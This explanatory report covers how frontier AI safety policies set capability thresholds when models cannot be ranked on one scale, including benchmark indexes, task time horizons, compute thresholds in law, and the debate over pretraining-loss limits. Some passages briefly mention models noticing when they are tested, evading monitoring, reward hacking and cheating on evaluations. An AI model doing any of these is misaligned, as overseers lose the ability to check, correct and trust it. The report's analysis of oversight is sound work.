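# Setting capability thresholds for AI models that cannot be ranked on one scale

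## Capability thresholds and incomparable models

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Many of them publish a safety policy that explains how they will test their models for abilities that could lead to severe harm and what they will do if they find such abilities. These policies commonly cover help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and the automation of AI research. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed.

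Most of these policies centre on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level or pattern of ability that triggers a stated duty, such as stronger safeguards or a halt, when a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily, but legislators have begun to build on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

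The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states the underlying rule as a conditional. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. In the paper's example, X is the ability to coach a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract this advice. It also requires the developer to guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that can meet neither requirement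 should not release such a model, or even store it.

Finding out whether a model has capability X is harder than writing the rule. Ideally, one would give the model and some basic equipment to talented people with no relevant expertise, ask them to build the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers usually judge whether a model has reached the threshold from its scores on easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score suggests that the model would be a bad substitute for an expert, but a good score doesn't show that it would be an adequate one. Because the tests are easier than the real task, some policies include a buffer, so that the duty begins when test results suggest that the model is close to the dangerous capability.

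When there is one danger and one score for it, every model can be placed on a single scale, and the threshold is a point on that scale. Setting a threshold is harder when several abilities matter and different models lead on different ones.

### Profiles, dominance and partial orders

A capability profile is the list of a model's scores on several abilities. Four invented models, scored from 0 to 100 on biology and on hacking, are enough to show how profiles can compare.

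| Model | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 80 |
| D | 59 | 59 |

Model X dominates model Y if X scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. C dominates A, B and D because it scores higher than each of them in both biology and hacking. Two models are incomparable if each beats the other on some ability, as is the case for every pair among A, B and D. A leads B by 35 points in biology and trails it by 35 in hacking. A leads D by 16 points in biology and trails it by 19 in hacking. B leads D by 16 points in hacking and trails it by 19 in biology.

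Dominance is a partial order, which is an ordering that may leave some pairs unranked. No model dominates itself, and if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. A total order ranks every pair, as height does for people of different heights. Each column of the table gives a total order. The order is C, A, D, B for biology and C, B, D, A for hacking. Unranked pairs appear only when both columns count. Adding another ability can create more unranked pairs (C would no longer dominate A if it were worse at chemistry), but it cannot rank a pair that was already unranked, because each model in that pair is still better than the other at one of the original abilities.

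Incomparable models are not tied, because any improvement to either model would break a tie, but two models can remain incomparable even after one improves a lot. If A and B were equally capable overall, raising A's biology score from 75 to 76 should put A ahead. But A and B are still incomparable after that change, and A would have to gain 35 points in hacking before it dominated B.

The definition of dominance varies a little between authors. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, count one model as dominating another only if it is strictly better on every ability. Under the standard definition, C would dominate a fifth model at (80, 60), but under theirs it would not, because the two tie on biology. Their argument for the stricter definition is that a user who cares only about biology has no performance-based reason to discard the fifth model. The same paper shows that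 the invented table is realistic. In public data where people compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the better one, Shan and colleagues found three models that no other model beat on code, mathematics and instruction-following all at once.

### Why two models may have no ranking

People say that two models "cannot be compared" in at least three situations, and the remedy differs from one to the next.

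The two models may have different strengths. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives a hypothetical case in which one model is good at generating ideas but struggles with the details of carrying them out, while another has the opposite strengths. Even if both were measured on the same tests without error, each would still be ahead on something. Neither would be ahead overall, so more testing could not settle which ranks higher. This is incomparability in the strict sense, and it describes A, B and D if we take their scores at face value.

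The scores may also come from different scales. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often run and score the same benchmark, or standard test, in different ways. Suppose D's developer let the model use software tools during the hacking test and A's developer did not. D's 59 and A's 40 would then be weak evidence of which model is the better hacker. Given the same tools, A might score 60, in which case it would dominate D and the two models would no longer seem incomparable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) treats two values as comparable only if both measure the same attribute, on the same version of the test data, in the same evaluation setup. Even a new version of the scoring software starts a separate class of results. Models can be ranked within a class, but the paper calls a ranking across classes "meaningless". It also leaves an unmeasured ability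 blank in a model's profile instead of recording it as zero, which matters for safety because a model that no one has tested on hacking may still be able to hack. Testing both models again in the same way would fix the mismatch in scales.

Scores are also noisy, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Each score is therefore an estimate with a margin of error. Suppose the hacking test cannot reliably separate models less than three points apart. It then cannot distinguish a model at 59 from one at 61, or the one at 61 from one at 63, but it can distinguish 59 from 63. Unlike dominance, being "too close to call" therefore does not carry over from pair to pair. It can also arise with a single ability, where true incomparability is impossible. Grynets and colleagues distinguish the two by working out dominance from the recorded scores and noting the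 uncertainty for each pair separately.

Collecting more data reduces noise. The procedure that Shan and colleagues propose collects votes on pairs of models, one ability at a time. It decides whether another model beats a given model on every ability only once the measured gap is large enough for a confidence level fixed in advance. Otherwise, it gathers more votes. With enough votes, it will separate two models that differ only slightly. For A and B, more votes will make it clearer that each leads on one ability.

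When a developer cannot rank two models, it makes sense to retest both under the same conditions and with more runs before concluding anything. Retesting can resolve the problem unless each model still outperforms the other on at least one test.

Thresholds, as well as models, are sometimes called incomparable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds of different companies as "often incomparable or unauditable". Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depends on how much additional harm to expect from the model, and OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. This mismatch between rules would persist even if all models could be ranked on one scale.

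### From an ordering to a yes or no

The word "threshold" ordinarily implies a single scale, on which a model "reaches" a level or is "above" or "below" it. Developers also use rankings to save work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common method called relative capability assessment, in which a developer clears a new model because it scores consistently lower than an older model already judged safe. The Forum's example uses only biology benchmarks, and in that domain the method is sound enough if the benchmarks are sound.

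When models differ in several abilities, a safety finding about one model carries over to another only if one of them is at least as capable as the other in every ability. Suppose a developer has studied A at length and judged it safe to release without special safeguards. This doesn't settle whether D is safe, because D is weaker than A in biology but stronger at hacking. Suppose instead that the developer found A dangerous. If extra ability never makes a model safer, C must count as dangerous too, because it is at least as capable as A in both areas. The finding doesn't establish whether B or D is dangerous.

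A partial order can leave two models unranked, but a safety policy must still settle which safeguards apply to each one. The safeguards are either in place on the day of release or they are not, so a developer that declines to classify D because it is neither above nor below A in effect exempts D from them. Developers also have to decide when the measurement is in doubt. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the level at which OpenAI's policy requires safeguards even during development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold in 2025 and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

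Sorting models into two groups does, however, ask for less than ranking them. A developer can decide that both A and B need safeguards without ever deciding which of them is the more capable. What it does need is a rule that covers every possible profile, and here there is a wide choice. A scalar threshold is a cut-off on one number, such as the computing power used in training or an average of test scores. A vector threshold is a list of cut-offs, one for each ability or danger, with a rule for combining them. Three arbitrary examples divide the invented models in three different ways:

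| The duty applies if the model scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 58 on average | no | no | yes | yes |
| at least 70 on either ability | yes | yes | yes | no |
| at least 70 on both abilities | no | no | yes | no |

A and B average 57.5, just under the first cut-off, and D averages 59, just over it, so of these three only D comes under the duty. A cut-off of 70 on either ability covers A and B but not D. C, which dominates the others, comes under the duty in every row, so the rows differ only on A, B and D, which are incomparable with one another.

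All such rules can be compared because each defines a trigger region, the set of all capability profiles at which the duty applies. On a chart with biology on the horizontal axis and hacking on the vertical axis, the averaging rule's region is everything on or above a slanting line. The "either" rule covers a band along the top and right-hand edges, and the "both" rule covers only the top right-hand corner. Other shapes are possible, including curved ones.

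Proposals for setting the threshold fall into four groups. The first reduces each model's capability profile to a single general measure and sets a threshold on it. The second sets a separate threshold for each danger, so a high biology score triggers safeguards against biological misuse regardless of the model's hacking score. The third, the profile approach, draws one boundary through the space of whole profiles, so a combination of abilities can trigger a duty even when no single score would. The fourth bases the trigger on something other than capability, such as the developer's size or how it releases the model.

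## The case for a single general measure

A cut-off on one number works well if a model's abilities tend to rise together. Models like A and B in the invented table, each strong where the other is weak, would be unusual, and most new models would beat most old ones at nearly everything. There is some reason to expect this pattern, because developers improve their models largely through more computing power, more data and better training methods, which tend to help in many subjects at once. Statistical studies of benchmark results also tend to find that one general factor accounts for much of the difference between models. If the gap between generations of models is large compared with the differences in what each model is good at, a single cut-off will sort models almost as well as a dozen separate ones.

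A general measure may also warn of dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Thresholds for biology and hacking cover only those two dangers. If a new model is unusually good at manipulating people, neither test will reveal it. An overall score would not identify the danger either, but a large jump would show that the model is well beyond anything the developer has studied, and that earlier safety findings may no longer hold. This works only for dangers that grow with general ability. A narrow tool for designing proteins could be dangerous and still have a low overall score.

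The remaining advantages are practical. An auditor can recalculate one published figure, a regulator can apply it to every company in the same way, and a legislature can state it in one sentence. A score that combines many tests is also less affected by flaws in any one of them.

Anyone who sets thresholds on a single measure still has to choose which one to use. The main candidates are an index of benchmark scores, the length of the tasks a model can complete, the computing power used to train it, and its pretraining loss, which OpenAI's leaders proposed as a measure in November 2026.

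### Combining benchmarks into one score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Averaging the results would not work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks. A benchmark can also separate models only while they are in the middle of its range, so it becomes less useful as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score close to 0% on a hard test, and a good model and an excellent one both score close to 100% on an easy test.

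The ECI gets round both problems with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that test designers use to score people who have answered different questions. In the one-dimensional version, each test-taker has a single ability, and each question has a difficulty and a slope:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. The ECI applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and the result is the model's expected score on the benchmark.

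An invented example shows how the method compares models that have never taken the same test.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not tested | 73% |

If both slopes are 1 and P's ability is set at 0, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 0, because P scores 50% on it. Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which the formula gives for a model 2 units above the difficulty, so Q's ability is 2. Q scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts Q 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty of 3. R scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts R 1 unit above its difficulty, at 4. R is therefore 4 units more capable than P, and we can compare the two because Q took both tests. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table: P would score about 5% on the hard benchmark, and R about 98% on the easy one.

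Real results never fit this neatly, so the statistical procedure estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together to find the values that best match all the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues did this for around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. If P were at 130 and Q at 150, each unit in the example would equal 10 points and R would be at 170.

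Epoch scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. It recalculates all scores as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. That would be awkward in a law, because a model could cross a fixed threshold without changing. A regulator could freeze one version of the index, but within a few years its benchmarks would be too easy to distinguish the most capable models.

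Epoch AI also publishes an uncertainty interval for each score. These are some of its values from the end of 2025:

| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.5 to 152.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 141.4 to 146.7 |

A threshold of 150 would have been hard to apply to this generation of models. Leaving aside GPT-5, which is at 150 by definition, seven models had intervals that included the threshold. A cautious rule could use the top of the interval instead of the central estimate. It would then cover Qwen3-Max, which would give its developer, Alibaba, a reason to publish more test results and narrow the interval.

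ECI scores have risen a good deal since then. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also calculates separate subject indexes on the same scale. Astra holds the record in mathematics, at 170, but scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The ECI ranks Astra first, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 leads in both subjects.

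Defenders of scalar thresholds can reply that the order of these two models hardly matters, since a threshold meant to cover one would probably cover both. It would separate them only if it fell in the narrow range between their scores. The best score rose from 132.3 in May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5), or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in software engineering equals about two and a half months of progress.

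A single measure can also show when progress speeds up. Epoch found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, starting around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Defenders of a single measure want this kind of general warning, and a policy could impose a duty when scores rise quickly as well as when they reach a set level.

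Such a duty has two difficulties. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the three measures in which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The size of the speed-up also depends on which model one treats as the start of the faster trend. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes benchmarks that it keeps private. In April 2026 it estimated that progress up to its Claude Mythos Preview model had sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 4.3, depending on that choice.

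### Measuring the length of tasks

An ECI of 166 means nothing on its own. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The hours describe how hard the task is rather than how long the model takes, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

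To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to complete self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The horizon is the human time at which this chance is 50%. The method is close to the IRT formula above, except that METR measures difficulty by human working time, while the ECI's difficulty estimates come from the models' results.

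The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item response theory (IRT) to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, and compared the results with how long the tasks took people. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

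Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. A threshold can still work without such a unit, since it only needs the measure to put models in the right order. The lack of one is a bigger problem for safety buffers, because a developer that applies safeguards at half the dangerous time horizon cannot tell how much further the model has to improve before it becomes dangerous.

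Time horizons have grown quickly. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

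By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To place the 50% point accurately, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above that level are unreliable. A METR researcher told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare, since a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Cheating also prevented METR from producing a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

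METR has since extended its measure with a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents the results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because METR did not time people on all of them.

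Errors in the human times matter more for a threshold than for a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results under different assumptions about those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at exactly a 40-hour threshold might then have a true horizon of 17 hours or 92 hours.

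Even so, time horizons and ECI scores have risen roughly in step, which is some evidence that both reflect a general ability. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, so at that rate its horizon would be about 21 hours. A working week is about twice that, a fair match given how uncertain the horizons are.

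Both measures rely heavily on tasks with clear right answers, and models do worse on other kinds of work. Some of METR's November tests required judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

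Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

A threshold in hours would trigger its duty well before a model could do that many hours of ordinary office work. This would be too cautious for some dangers, but it may be appropriate for hacking, since a break-in either works or fails, much like the tasks in METR's tests.

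### Training compute in current law

Lawmakers have chosen a cruder measure than either of these, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and it does not depend on the choice of tests.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the training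 compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered users.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same figure for general models and a lower one for models trained on biological data. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law has a procedure like the EU's for designating a model below the threshold.

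Supporters of these rules defend compute as a first filter. In their view, compute only helps identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests then determine which safeguards each one needs. False alarms are acceptable in a filter because they lead only to unnecessary evaluations. Missing a dangerous model is worse because it may go unexamined.

Some capable models fall below the EU's compute threshold. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, almost four times the threshold. Six months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet R1 has the higher ECI, 139.3 compared with 127.7 for Llama 3.1-405B, and their intervals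 do not overlap. A filter based on compute alone would have selected only the weaker model.

R1 is part of a wider trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of around six each year. At that rate, an ability that first required 10^25 operations would require about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and less than 3 × 10^23 after two years. Within about fifteen months, developers could match a model that only just reached California's threshold while staying below the EU's lower one. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer, and neither adds to its training compute.

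The filter is better at catching the first model to reach a new level of ability. As long as the leading developers keep training with more compute, that model will probably be one of the largest of its day and well above the threshold. Regulators could then study it and learn what to look for in the smaller models that catch up later. But those smaller models would be just as capable of causing harm, and by then many more developers could build them. The European Commission could designate such models individually under Annex XIII. California and New York would have to change their laws to cover them, and a threshold that fell sixfold every year to keep pace would soon cover small companies and university laboratories.

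## Pretraining loss as a common limit

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep learning to train equally good models with fewer operations. Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem, since it measures how well the trained model predicts text it has never seen. Two models that predict the same text equally well have the same loss, even if one took six times as much compute to train.

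On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December that such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable. Both men published the kind of loss figures that AI companies usually keep private.

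### How loss is calculated

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Pretraining loss describes only this base model, before later stages, above all reinforcement learning, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems.

To measure it, a developer takes text that it kept out of the training data and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and what counts is the probability it then assigns to "chocolate". The loss is an average over all the tokens in the text:

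loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.03, and most of it comes from the third token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2.8. On average, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

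A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A program can store a text in less space by giving shorter codes to more probable tokens, and the ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂(p) bits long. A model with a loss of 0.69 nats per token could therefore compress a text to about one bit per token.

### Pachocki's case for a limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the specialized techniques in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a good predictor on a very large body of text. In Pachocki's view, surprising new abilities mostly appear when prediction improves. If that is right, a developer can use loss to follow progress even in abilities that nobody has written a test for.

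Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, to which the last column adds the equivalent perplexity:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
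| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well in that range, partly because models will more often notice when someone is testing them.

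He therefore wants developers to agree in advance on how to evaluate such models, and to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Lower loss is better, so the limit is a floor. Developers would commit not to train a model whose loss falls below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Once they reached the milestone, they would move on to the next limit.

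OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, raised the idea again on 30 November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they would use perplexity alongside other tests, and the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. They did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass. OpenAI also said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

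Any precise limit is hard to justify. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extending a recent trend, and no theory connects a given loss to a given ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Like any overall score, loss can give only a general warning.

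### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, since it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces his figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

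| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3's AECI score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

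GPT-4.5 and o3 are a harder case for a single general measure, because pretraining loss and the AECI rank them in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the AECI. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, and a limit at an AECI of 145 would have done the reverse. Each measure ranks all models on its own, but GPT-4.5 and o3 are incomparable when both measures are used, because neither model is ahead on both. Choosing a general measure doesn't remove the problem of incomparable models if there are several general measures to choose from.

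Epoch AI's public index gives the same order, so the reversal does not depend on the AECI's private benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 (interval 134.9 to 139.4) and o3 scores 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5).

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift their measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous route. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to obtain the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Lorica, summarising the reply, notes that developers could also spend the time at the limit finding better training methods, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

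Kaplan worries most about recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. He would track it by measuring overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit them. Kaplan calls the current evidence preliminary and says a solid science of alignment doesn't yet exist.

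### A break in one trend but not in the other

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one.

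With 13 models, the exact ratio depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that METR puts it at four to ten times. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was still falling steadily in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

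Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026, although one would expect both to bend upwards at about that time if better prediction were the main source of new abilities. In earlier years, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, even though Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between them. The ECI did accelerate in 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

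On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Models can write at length in the tests behind both the ECI and METR's index, so progress in either ability raises the score. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from longer and better reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, with the total rising at a fairly steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

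Trends at individual companies fit the idea that reasoning training can raise scores by itself. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

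A rule triggered by sudden acceleration in OpenAI's loss would therefore have taken effect in early 2026 but not when reasoning models arrived, while the same rule applied to the ECI would have done the reverse. Both triggers would have been accurate for what they measured, and both reasoning training and better prediction can make models more capable.

### How much progress a limit would leave

Kaplan's examples prove that models can improve at a constant loss, but a few hand-picked models cannot show how fast models usually improve this way. Ivanov tried to estimate this rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can measure such a model's loss if its base model is also available.

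Ivanov took 19 reasoning models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each base model he measured the loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material that had appeared after the models' training data ended. He then fitted a linear equation that predicts a finished model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date:

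ECI = constant + a × loss + b × release date

The coefficient b is the yearly gain for models with the same loss, so it captures everything else that improves over time, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

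If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that now take a year would take nearly two. Ivanov observes that half speed could even be right, so the size of the slowdown is no reason to dismiss the proposal.

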